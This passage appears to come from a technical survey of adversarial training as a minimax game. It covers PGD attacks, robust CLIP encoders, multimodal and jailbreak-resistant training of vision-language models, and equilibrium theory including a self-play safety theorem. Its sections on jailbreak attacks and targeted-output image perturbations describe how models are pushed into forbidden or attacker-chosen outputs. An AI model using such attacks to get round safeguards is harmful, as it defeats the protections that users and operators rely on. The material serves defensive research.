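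This objective has no separate term for clean inputs, but a model with a low worst-case loss also has a low loss on them. The attacker may choose $\delta = 0$, so the worst-case loss on an input is never below the loss on the unaltered input. The model may still do worse on clean inputs than a model trained only on clean inputs, and much of the later research tries to reduce that gap.

### Projected gradient descent

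Nobody can solve either half of the problem exactly for a large neural network. For the inner half, most researchers use projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attacker is climbing, so "ascent" would be more accurate.) It starts at the clean image or a random point near it and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of the current image.
2. Add a fixed amount $\eta$ to each pixel whose gradient is positive, and subtract $\eta$ from each pixel whose gradient is negative.
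3. Move any pixel that has left the permitted set back to the nearest permitted value.

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, write this as

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L)\big),$$

where $B(x,\epsilon)$ is the set of images within the budget of the clean image $x$. The sign appears because of the way the budget limits each pixel separately. Near the current image, a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. If each $|\delta_i|$ can be at most $\eta$, the sum is largest when every pixel moves the full distance in the direction of its own gradient, which gives $\eta\sum_i |g_i|$.

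Suppose an image has three pixels with values (120, 64, 254), and the attack has a budget of 4 and a step of 3. If the gradient is (0.08, −0.002, 0.01), the signed step leads to (123, 61, 257), and the last value goes back to 255, the maximum for a pixel. The predicted rise in the loss is $3 \times 0.08 + 3 \times 0.002 + 1 \times 0.01 = 0.256$, nearly all of it from the first pixel. If the gradient at the new image is (0.05, 0.004, −0.01), the next step leads to (126, 64, 252). The value 126 is 6 away from the original 120, so it goes back to 124, and the result is (124, 64, 252). The middle pixel has returned to its original value because its gradient changed sign after the first step, a change that a single large step would have missed.

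The defender then holds the perturbed image fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times as many passes as ordinary training. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, put the usual extra computation at 5 to 10 times.

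PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so a model's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its accuracy against a perfect attacker. Researchers therefore usually test with a stronger search than they train with. A common choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. Its main component is APGD, a version of PGD that needs no hand-tuned settings.

### What the attacker maximises in CLIP

An encoder like CLIP's has no fixed list of classes, so the training designer must choose which loss the attacker should raise. The usual reference points are TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) and FARE (Schlarmann et al., 2024). *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong et al., 2026) writes out both losses, compares the two methods, and combines them into a third, CARE.

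TeCoA attacks the match between an image and the name of its class. Let $t_c$ be CLIP's embedding of the sentence "This is a photo of a ..." with class $c$ filled in, and let $f_\theta$ now be the image encoder. The training solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t_y)/\tau)}{\sum_c \exp(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t_c)/\tau)}.$$

The attacker moves the image's embedding away from the right sentence and towards the wrong ones, and the defender moves it back. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way. Nguyen and colleagues leave out CLIP's scale factor $\tau$, but without it even a perfect match could get a probability of only 0.7% among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection they used for training.

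FARE uses neither labels nor text. It compares the embedding of the perturbed image with the embedding that the original encoder, with parameters $\theta_0$, gave the clean image:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \big\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

If this distance is small, the image keeps roughly its old relation to every possible sentence, including sentences that never came up in training. For any text vector $v$ of length one,

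$$\big|v\cdot f_\theta(x+\delta) - v\cdot f_{\theta_0}(x)\big| \;\le\; \big\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2,$$

because the product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. TeCoA has no such property. It only separates the classes in its training list.

The measurements fit this difference. In the table, clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the encoder classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The encoder is ViT-L/14, a large CLIP image encoder. Fine-tuning used ImageNet and PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255, and testing used AutoAttack with the same budget on 1,000 images per dataset. The columns for other datasets show averages over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

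| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |
| CARE | 78.1% | 47.1% | 62.2% | 34.5% |

An unprotected CLIP encoder has zero accuracy under this attack, although no pixel changes by more than 1.6% of its range. TeCoA does much better than FARE on ImageNet, whose class names it was trained on, but loses more clean accuracy on other datasets. On Stanford Cars, which tests the ability to distinguish car models, clean accuracy falls from 77.9% to 37.9% with TeCoA and to 63.8% with FARE.

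### The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy

An invented example shows why robustness can reduce clean accuracy even when training works perfectly. Suppose a model can use two measurements to tell dogs from cats. Measurement A is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, but has the wrong sign in 20% of pictures. Measurement B is +0.1 for a dog and −0.1 for a cat, and has the wrong sign in only 5%. On clean pictures, a model that relies on A is right 80% of the time and one that relies on B is right 95% of the time. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 can always reverse the sign of B but never that of A, so robust accuracy is still 80% for the model that relies on A but 0% for the one that relies on B. Ordinary training will therefore produce a model that relies on B, while adversarial training will produce one that relies on A.

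Real encoders also lose clean accuracy for reasons that better training can remove. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that FARE's training is unstable at first, with clean accuracy dropping sharply when the budget is large. Their method, LORE, keeps FARE's attack and adds a limit on how far the embeddings of clean images may move:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|f_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2.$$

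FARE already keeps clean embeddings somewhat close to the originals, since the attacker can choose $\delta = 0$, but its objective counts only the worst case. Suppose one encoder moves clean embeddings by a squared distance of 3 and attacked ones by 4, while another moves them by 1 and 5. Under FARE, the first encoder is better because its worst case is 4 rather than 5. If LORE limits the squared distance for clean images to 2, only the second encoder qualifies.

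To enforce the limit, Khodabandeh and colleagues charge a price $\lambda(x) \ge 0$ for breaking it. The loss becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda(x)\big(\|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2 - \rho\|f_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2\big),$$

and a small second network sets the price for each image. For every batch, the training finds the perturbations with PGD, takes several steps that lower this loss by changing the encoder, and then takes one step on the price network. The price goes up where clean embeddings have moved too far and down where there is room to spare.

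With CLIP's smaller ViT-B/32 encoder and a training budget of 4, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 59.8% for the original encoder, 42.6% for FARE and 50.1% for LORE. Under APGD attacks with the same budget, FARE scored 10.7% and LORE 17.8%. Across 13 other datasets, LORE averaged 50.2% on clean images and 22.5% under attack, compared with 44.7% and 18.2% for FARE.

LORE is also more robust than FARE, even though its constraint can only rule encoders out and so can't reduce the lowest achievable worst-case loss. FARE's training must therefore be stopping well short of its own best solution, and Khodabandeh and colleagues think the constraint steers training away from poor local minima. LORE doesn't always improve robustness. With the small version of DINOv2, a vision encoder outside the CLIP family, and a budget of 4, it raised clean accuracy from 69.2% to 77.3% but left robust accuracy almost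 unchanged, at 30.3% against 30.7%.

The constraint also limits the change in an image's cosine similarity to any text to at most $2\sqrt{\rho}$. This guarantee is weak at $\rho = 0.1$, the value used in one of the paper's main comparisons, because it allows a change of 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. The measured accuracies are better evidence that LORE preserves the encoder's abilities.

### CARE

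CARE, from July 2026, starts from the observation that TeCoA and FARE fail in different places. It trains one copy of the encoder in each way and averages the copies into a third. For every batch, Nguyen and colleagues go through four steps:

1. Run five steps of PGD to find a perturbation that disturbs both copies.
2. From that starting point, run five more steps separately for each copy, using TeCoA's loss for one and FARE's for the other.
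3. Update each copy on its own attacked images, with an extra term that ties it to the other copy on clean images.
4. Move the parameters of the third encoder slightly towards the average of the two copies.

With $\theta_T$ and $\theta_F$ for the copies trained in TeCoA's and FARE's way, and $z$ for the vector of similarities between an image and all the class sentences, the losses in step 3 are

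$$L_T = L_{\text{TeCoA}} - \cos\big(f_{\theta_T}(x),\, f_{\theta_F}(x)\big), \qquad L_F = L_{\text{FARE}} - \cos\big(z(x,\theta_F),\, z(x,\theta_T)\big).$$

Each copy learns from the other the thing it does not train directly, which is the embedding for one and the match with text for the other. The extra terms also stop the copies from drifting apart, since averaging the parameters of two very different networks usually gives a bad network. Step 4 is

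$$\theta_{\text{CARE}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{CARE}} + 0.001\Big(\tfrac12\theta_T + \tfrac12\theta_F\Big).$$

The finished encoder runs as fast as an ordinary one. Training takes more compute than with TeCoA or FARE, because the attack search makes about 20 passes through an encoder per batch instead of 10.

Among the three protected encoders in the table above, CARE leads in every column. The copy trained with TeCoA's method reached 49.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet, more than CARE's 47.1%, but only 28.4% on the other datasets. With the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, TeCoA did better than CARE under attack on ImageNet (28.6% to 25.4%), but CARE still led on the other datasets (25.6% to 23.0%).

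Nguyen and colleagues also put the encoders into LLaVA, the model from *Visual Instruction Tuning* that joins a CLIP encoder to a language model, without retraining the rest of the model. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, an attack with a budget of 4 cut accuracy with the original encoder from 74.5% to zero. Under the same attack, accuracy was 31.7% with TeCoA, 30.5% with FARE and 34.8% with CARE. On clean images, however, FARE was the most accurate of the protected encoders, with 68.3% against CARE's 66.3%.

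### Adversarial training from the start

TeCoA, FARE, LORE and CARE all repair a finished encoder, using about a million labelled photographs or fewer. Wang and colleagues suspected that this short repair makes an encoder overfit to ImageNet, and trained one adversarially from the beginning. They used CLIP's own loss, here written $L_{\text{con}}$, but let an attacker perturb the images:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{\text{con}}(x+\delta,\,y).$$

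Here $y$ is the batch of captions. The attacker tries to make images match the wrong captions. The text encoder learned from clean data beforehand and stayed fixed.

Training at full strength throughout would take an impractical amount of compute, so most of the training used small images and short attacks. The encoder saw 5.12 billion samples at 112 × 112 pixels with two attack steps, then 512 million at 224 × 224 with three steps, and finally 128 million at 336 × 336 with four steps. The attack budget was 4 until the last stage, when it rose to 8. The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Few defenders could afford that, but anyone can reuse the trained encoder.

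The defence has a second layer, in the stage where the language model learns to answer questions about pictures. If $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the right answer and $q$ is the question, the training solves

$$\min_{\phi}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\phi\big(y_t \,\big|\, x+\delta,\; q,\; y_{<t}\big),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the parameters being trained and $y_{<t}$ for the earlier tokens of the answer. The attacker perturbs the image so that the model mispredicts the next token. With a budget of 8 this stage took about a day and a half on 32 graphics processors. Wang and colleagues also tried it with an ordinary CLIP encoder, and the model collapsed completely. It seems that the language model can learn little from attacked images if the encoder has already scrambled them.

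The results below are for VQAv2 questions. The tests under attack used 500 randomly chosen samples and a sequence of attacks, from weak to computationally intensive, while the clean tests used all the available samples.

| LLaVA model | Clean | Budget of 4 | Budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| FARE encoder | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| Encoder trained adversarially from the start | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
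| The same, plus adversarial instruction tuning with a budget of 4 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial instruction tuning with a budget of 8 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

The new encoder doubled FARE's robust accuracy with no loss on clean questions. The trade-off reappears in the last row, where tuning with a budget of 8 gained 11 points against the strongest attack but lost 5 on clean images.

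As a plain image classifier, the new encoder correctly labeled 74.8% of clean ImageNet images and 60.0% under APGD attacks with a budget of 4. In the same test, Wang and colleagues measured 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. Nguyen and colleagues' figures for those two methods were within about two points of these, so the gap between 60.0% and CARE's 47.1% is probably too large to come from the choice of test images. But the training method doesn't explain the whole gap, because the new encoder is also a larger network, takes higher-resolution images and learned from more data with better captions. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the new encoder did worse than FARE, with a robust accuracy of 5.0% against 11.1%.

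### Attacks on several modalities at once

In all of these games the attacker changes only the image. When a model also takes in sound and text, the attacker has to decide how to divide the effort. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, work out an approximate answer. They let the attacker perturb the features $x_m$ that the model computes from modality $m$, with a budget proportional to their size: $\|\delta_m\| \le w_m \lambda \|x_m\|$. Here $\lambda$ is the overall strength of the attack and the shares $w_m$ add up to 1. To a first approximation, the best perturbation follows the gradient, and it raises the loss by the length of the gradient times the length of the step:

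$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m\, \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|\,\|x_m\|.$$

So the product $\|\nabla_{x_m} L\|\,\|x_m\|$ measures how vulnerable a modality is. Suppose it is 4 for video, 2 for text and 1 for audio, and $\lambda = 0.2$. Equal shares raise the loss by about 0.47, shares in proportion to vulnerability (4/7, 2/7 and 1/7) raise it by 0.60, and putting everything into the video raises it by 0.80. Under this approximation, the attacker should concentrate on the most vulnerable modality. But real losses curve, so spreading the budget may do better for large perturbations. Zhang and colleagues use an intermediate allocation and can adjust how concentrated it is. It lowered the accuracy of four adversarially trained models on CMU-MOSEI, a collection of video clips for judging sentiment, by 0.6 to 8.1 points more than equal shares did.

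Training the defender against this stronger, reallocated attack worked badly. Zhang and colleagues rely on fast adversarial training, which replaces the many steps of PGD with a single step and often starts from the previous round's perturbation. That perturbation is a poor starting point when the shares keep changing. Robust accuracy ranged from 18% to 52%, depending on the fast method.

Their defence, VARMAT, therefore leaves the budgets equal and adds a penalty on the gradients:

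$$\min_\theta\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \beta\sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|.$$

For each batch, the training computes the gradient for every modality, takes one attack step, adds the lengths of the gradients on clean features to the loss, and updates the model. A modality with a large gradient contributes more to the penalty, so training works on it harder, without anyone having to choose weights. (The gradients from different modalities can also pull shared parameters in conflicting directions.)

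On CMU-MOSEI, PGD with $\lambda = 0.5$ reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 0%, while a model trained with the simplest fast method kept 55.8%. VARMAT raised this to 68.5%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 79%. It added 4 or 5 points to three more elaborate fast methods. Its largest gain overall was 22 points, on a humour-recognition dataset. On AVMNIST, which pairs pictures of digits with audio, the best accuracy under PGD was only 11.1%, with a loss of almost 6 points in clean accuracy. The penalty added very little time per batch, and training ran on a single graphics processor. Because the perturbations apply to features, these figures do not directly measure how well the model resists an attacker who can only alter the recording itself.

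A conversational model needs a different loss, because an attacker may want a forbidden answer rather than a wrong label. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* applies adversarial training, alternating between generating adversarial noise and updating the model. The same loop can cover images and text together, with PGD perturbing the image and a token-by-token search altering the text in each round. The defender then updates the projector and the language model so that the model refuses the attacked request but still answers ordinary questions.

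Training the projector is cheap because it is a tiny part of the model, but it has a pitfall. If the loss only compares the projector's output for a perturbed image with its output for the clean one, a projector that returned the same vector for every picture would score perfectly. FARE avoids this by comparing with a frozen encoder. Joint training avoids it by keeping a loss on ordinary conversations, which raises the question of how to weight the two losses. One scheme tracks a moving average of each, $M_{\text{norm}}$ for ordinary conversations and $M_{\text{adv}}$ for attacks, and sets

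$$W_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M_{\text{adv}}}{M_{\text{norm}} + M_{\text{adv}}}, \qquad W_{\text{norm}} = 1 - W_{\text{adv}}.$$

If the average losses are 1.5 for attacks and 0.5 for ordinary conversations, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. As the model gets better at refusing attacks, the weight moves back towards ordinary conversations. With this rule, the designer doesn't have to fix a ratio in advance, but the larger loss gets most of the weight even when its size doesn't reflect a greater need for training, for instance when it sums over longer answers.

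### UniGame and a learned attacker

Some multimodal models both generate images and answer questions about them. *UniGame* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability to produce attacks. A small added network, the perturber, shifts the model's visual tokens by a limited amount $\delta$. The model's image generator turns the shifted tokens into a picture, which the question-answering part of the model must then interpret correctly. This resembles self-play between language models, except that both players are parts of one system.

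The perturber $C$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_U\big(a \,\big|\, \mathrm{Enc}(G(C(z))),\, q\big)\big] - \lambda\|\delta\|^2,$$

where $z$ stands for the visual tokens, $G$ for the image generator, $\mathrm{Enc}$ for the encoder, and $p_U(a\,|\,\cdot\,q)$ for the probability that the model gives the right answer $a$ to the question $q$. In each round the perturber produces candidate pictures. A check with CLIP discards those whose meaning has changed too much, and the ones that the model finds hardest go into a store of 50. The model then learns from ordinary pictures and stored ones together, and the perturber learns from the model's mistakes.

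The check is needed because a perturbation can change the right answer. If the question is how many apples are on the table and the perturbation removes one, training on the original answer would teach the model the wrong count. CLIP similarity is a fairly crude safeguard, since two pictures that differ by one apple will probably still score as very similar.

Su and colleagues tested the method mainly on Janus-Pro-7B. Accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 78.2% to 83.4%, compared with 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Attacking the tokens alone gave 78.9%, worse than ordinary fine-tuning, but decoding the perturbed tokens into images raised accuracy to 81.5%, even without the check or the store. The perturber has 2.1 million parameters, and all the trainable parts together make up about 1.4% of the model. Adding UniGame to a smaller model that had already been fine-tuned another way took about ten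 GPU hours.

These results are on clean inputs, so adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy here instead of reducing it, probably because the perturbed pictures are realistic and work as additional training examples. The evidence on robustness is weaker. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points on AdVQA, a set of deliberately misleading questions, and by 4.8 points on a set of difficult natural photographs, but both test sets are static, so they show little about adaptive attacks.

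In principle, a learned perturber is also a weaker opponent than PGD, because the same network generates the perturbations for all inputs, just as DataSentinel's training uses the same text across inputs.

### Attacks that the training did not include

Critics of adversarial training object that a model learns to resist only the attack it trained on. "Attack" here could mean either the set of permitted perturbations or the procedure for searching that set, which together make up the inner maximisation.

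The evidence on the search procedure mostly contradicts the objection. FARE trains without class labels, yet its encoder kept 33.3% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack's label-based attacks, while the original encoder kept none. Wang and colleagues trained their encoder with two to four attack steps, and it still classified 60.0% of the images correctly under 100-step attacks on two different losses. Single-step training is riskier because it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model resists the single-step attack but suddenly fails against PGD.

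Attacks stronger than those used in training do more harm, but the training still gives some protection against them. With a training budget of 2, FARE's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 46.1% under attacks of size 2 to 16.6% under attacks of size 4, and CARE's fell from 64.2% to 40.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried to make the models output six specific sentences, using ten images for each. With an attack budget of 4, this never worked on the protected models. With a budget of 16, it worked in 65% of attempts against the FARE encoder, which had trained with a budget of 4, and in 2 of 60 attempts (3.3%) against their own model, which had trained with a budget of 8. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training at a strength of 0.01 gave considerable protection against attacks at 0.5.

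A low attack success rate can be misleading, because a model that ignores its input is hard to steer but not very useful. The LLaVA model with a TeCoA encoder output the attacker's sentence in only 26.7% of attempts at a budget of 16, but its captions often had little to do with the picture. Under the attack with a budget of 4, its captions scored 65 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 121 for the model with Wang and colleagues' encoder.

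A model can overfit to the attack rules used in its training, as an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows most clearly. They penalised the full vulnerability measure, $\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|\,\|x_m\|$, instead of the gradient alone. Because the attacker's budget was proportional to $\|x_m\|$, the model could reduce that budget by shrinking its features. With one of the fast methods, robust accuracy rose to 72.8%, compared with 65.6% for VARMAT. When they attacked the raw inputs instead of the features, the accuracy of the model with the full penalty fell to 2.8%, compared with 53.7% for VARMAT.

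Resistance to small perturbations also doesn't carry over reliably to other kinds of changes. Khodabandeh and colleagues tested encoders on ImageNet-C, which contains images with ordinary defects such as blur and compression. FARE lost a good deal of accuracy compared with the original CLIP. LORE did much better than FARE and even beat the original CLIP on compressed images.

Wang and colleagues noticed that with a budget of 16, the perturbations that worked on their most robust models began to look like pieces of the target sentence written across the picture. They suggest adding images that contain text to the training data. A photograph with a clearly legible instruction is far outside any of these pixel budgets, so high robust accuracy is weak evidence of how a model will respond to prompt injection through images.

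## When the game has a solution, and what the solution guarantees

Adversarial training alternates between attacker and defender and stops after a set number of rounds. It can settle only if the game has a saddle point, also called an equilibrium. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game has one if each player has finitely many strategies and may randomise among them.

### What von Neumann's theorem needs

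Let $P_{ij}$ be the payoff when the defender uses defence $i$ and the attacker uses attack $j$. If they choose these with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_j$, the theorem states that

$$\min_p \max_q \sum_{i,j} p_i P_{ij} q_j = \max_q \min_p \sum_{i,j} p_i P_{ij} q_j.$$

The order of moves then makes no difference, which is why the coin toss in the two-filter game could close the gap between 0.2 and 0.8. The proof relies on the facts that the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities and that any blend of two mixed strategies is also a mixed strategy.

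Deep networks do not fit this setting. The loss is neither linear nor convex in a network's parameters. Finiteness is arguably the smaller obstacle, since pixels and parameters stored in a computer take only finitely many values, but a mixed strategy would then have to assign a probability to every possible network. A defender who deploys one network plays a pure strategy, and the theorem gives no guarantee for pure strategies.

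One way to make the game solvable is to limit it to a fixed set of strategies. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) takes a list of strong attacks and defences, calculates the payoff for each pairing, and finds the best mixture by linear programming. The minimax theorem applies in full to this smaller game, but its guarantee covers only the attacks on the list.

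### Minimax and maximin defences

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, show what happens when each player responds only to the other's last move. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and attacked it with a single signed gradient step of up to a tenth of the pixel range. They then retrained the classifier on the attacked images and attacked it again, repeating this for 80 rounds. The table gives error rates on test images.

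| Classifier | First attack | Second attack | Worst of the attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.3% | 21.5% | 93.3% |
| Retrained on the first attack | 1.1% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Retrained on the second attack | 90.4% | 1.0% | 90.4% |
| After 80 rounds | 8.7% | 5.3% | 13.1% |
| Minimax defence | 8.2% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Retraining on the second attack made the classifier forget the first almost completely. The minimax defence avoids this by taking the attacker's reply into account. Let $f(u,v)$ be the error risk for a classifier with parameters $u$ and an attacker with parameters $v$, and let $v^*(u)$ be the attacker's best reply. When the defender changes $u$, the risk changes by

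$$\frac{df}{du} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial v^*}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}.$$

Ordinary alternation uses only the direct effect, $\partial f/\partial u$. Hamm and Mehra approximate the indirect effect, through the attacker's response, by having the defender minimise $f(u,v) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\partial f/\partial v\|^2$. The added term penalises classifiers whose risk would rise quickly if the attacker adjusted. It helps because simulated attackers stop well short of the maximum. At an unconstrained maximum, $\partial f/\partial v$ would be zero and the penalty would have no effect on the gradient.

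The maximin solution reverses the order, so the attacker commits first and the defender replies. Hamm and Mehra computed both solutions, using a small neural network as the attacker. Test error settled higher in the minimax runs than in the maximin runs, which is consistent with a gap between the two solutions, although their method finds only local solutions. At the largest budget, the minimax classifier misclassified 36.4% of images under a newly trained attack network, compared with 89.7% for a classifier trained by plain alternation. The two classifiers did about equally well at the two smallest budgets, and also on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

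The guarantee also covers only the class of attacks included in the game. The minimax classifier in the table was trained against gradient steps, and it misclassified 95.6% of images when a trained network with the same budget generated the attack.

### Why alternating updates can cycle

The payoff $f(x,y) = xy$ is the simplest case in which following gradients fails. The defender chooses a number $x$ to make the product small, and the attacker chooses $y$ to make it large. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, because for any nonzero $x$ the attacker can make the product as large as they like.

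The derivatives are $\partial f/\partial x = y$ and $\partial f/\partial y = x$. If both players take a step of size $\eta$ at the same time,

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The pair circles the equilibrium and moves farther from it with every step. Starting from $(1,0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, it completes one circuit in about 63 steps, and after 100 steps its distance has grown from 1 to 1.64.

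If the attacker waits for the defender's new position, then $y' = y + \eta x'$. Substituting shows that

$$x'^2 - \eta x'y' + y'^2 = x^2 - \eta xy + y^2,$$

so the pair stays on a fixed ellipse and cycles for ever. Each player keeps improving against the other's current position, and neither gets any closer to the solution.

Hamm and Mehra's penalty makes this example converge. Since $\|\partial f/\partial y\|^2 = x^2$, setting $\gamma = 1$ changes the defender's step to $x' = x - \eta(y + x)$, which pulls $x$ towards zero. With the same start and step size and simultaneous moves, the distance from $(0,0)$ after 100 steps is about 0.01. Averaging the positions also works, because their mean over a full cycle is close to $(0,0)$. For networks, the safer counterpart to averaging is to keep several classifiers and choose between them at random.

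### Randomised classifiers

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that a deterministic classifier generally can't be part of an equilibrium. They consider binary classifiers, data that can fall anywhere in the input space, and an attacker who can move each input a limited distance. If the attacker faces no penalty for moving inputs, a trivial equilibrium may exist in which the attacker pushes everything towards the decision boundary and the defender can do nothing to stop it. But with even a small penalty per input moved, or per unit of distance, no pair of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium.

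When the attacker is penalized for each input it moves, it moves only inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it. This leaves a strip on one side of the boundary with no inputs from one of the two classes. The defender's best reply is to relabel that strip, and the original attack is then no longer optimal. The max-min value is therefore strictly below the min-max value, so an attack prepared without knowing the classifier does worse than one tailored to it.

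They also proved that some mixture always beats any given deterministic classifier $h_1$ in this game. To build it, the defender finds the optimal attack on $h_1$, trains a second classifier $h_2$ as the best reply to that attack, and picks one of the two at random for each input, choosing $h_1$ most of the time. An attack that works on one classifier will often fail on the other.

In their CIFAR-10 test, accuracy under adaptive PGD rose from 42% for an adversarially trained classifier to 55% for a mixture, while clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. But the 55% is probably too high, because the attacks in the test were evidently not the strongest available. The adversarially trained member of the mixture had a weight of 0.8. If it was as vulnerable as the classifier tested alone, an attacker could have targeted only that member and limited the mixture's accuracy to at most $0.8 \times 42\%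 + 0.2 \times 100\% = 53.6\%$. For a second attack, the reported accuracy is 53%, but the same calculation gives a maximum of 48%.

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both players randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) answered this with a theorem and a small example. In the example, half the data lies at 0 with the label −1, and the other half is split evenly between −1 and 1 with the label +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier assigns the label +1 only to points left of −½, and the other only to points right of ½. Each is wrong on a quarter of the clean data and on all of the data under attack.

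Now suppose the defender chooses between the two classifiers by a coin toss. The attacker can still fool both classifiers on the +1 points by moving those points to 0. But a point that starts at 0 must move left or right, and each direction fools only one classifier. The error rate is therefore $\frac12 \times 1 + \frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac34$. If the attacker also chooses the direction by a coin toss, neither player can improve. This value applies when the defender has only these two classifiers. A third classifier that always answers −1 would be wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker did.

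The theorem extends the zero gap between the min-max and max-min values to infinite sets of classifiers. The defender may use any probability distribution over classifiers, and the attacker may move each input at random within the budget. The loss must be bounded and upper semi-continuous, as the ordinary error count is if a point exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error. The proof uses the compactness of the set of possible attacks in place of von Neumann's finite lists. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, and the defender can come as close to the optimum as desired. An exact equilibrium exists if, for example, the set of classifiers is finite.

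Finding the mixture is much harder than proving that it exists. Meunier and colleagues note that computing the best attack on a mixture is usually NP-hard. If an oracle supplied attacks accurate to within $\delta$, their algorithm for weighting $L$ given classifiers would come within

$$2\delta + \frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the optimum after $T$ rounds, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. With four classifiers, $M = 1$ and a perfect oracle, a guarantee of one percentage point takes 160,000 rounds. On CIFAR-10 they used a heuristic version with up to four networks and gained a little over one point of robust accuracy compared with a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

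### A safety guarantee for every prompt

The self-play theorem in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a far stronger conclusion, that at equilibrium the language model responds safely to every prompt. The paper was first posted in June 2025 and is by a different team from DataSentinel's.

An attacker policy $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $a$, a defender policy $\pi_D$ writes a response $d$, and a reward model gives the pair a score $r(a,d)$. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one, so the sign is the reverse of the payoffs used so far. The theorem has three premises:

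1. The game is zero-sum, and each player cares only about $r$.
2. Training has converged to an equilibrium $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$.
3. The reward model judges correctly. It gives −1 to every unsafe response and at least 0 to every safe one, including a plain refusal.

At equilibrium, the defender never gives an unsafe response to any prompt. Suppose it did for some prompt $a_0$. An attacker who always sent $a_0$ would bring the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so the equilibrium score is −1 or lower. But a defender who refused everything would score at least 0 against any attacker, so the defender could gain by switching to constant refusal, which is impossible at equilibrium.

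The argument treats the response to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their responses. With sampling, the argument limits only the average score. If safe responses to $a_0$ score $s$ and a share $q$ of the responses is unsafe, the average score is $(1-q)s - q$, which is non-negative when $q \le s/(1+s)$. With $s = 1$ and an equilibrium score of 0, half the responses to $a_0$ could be unsafe without giving the attacker a reason to send it.

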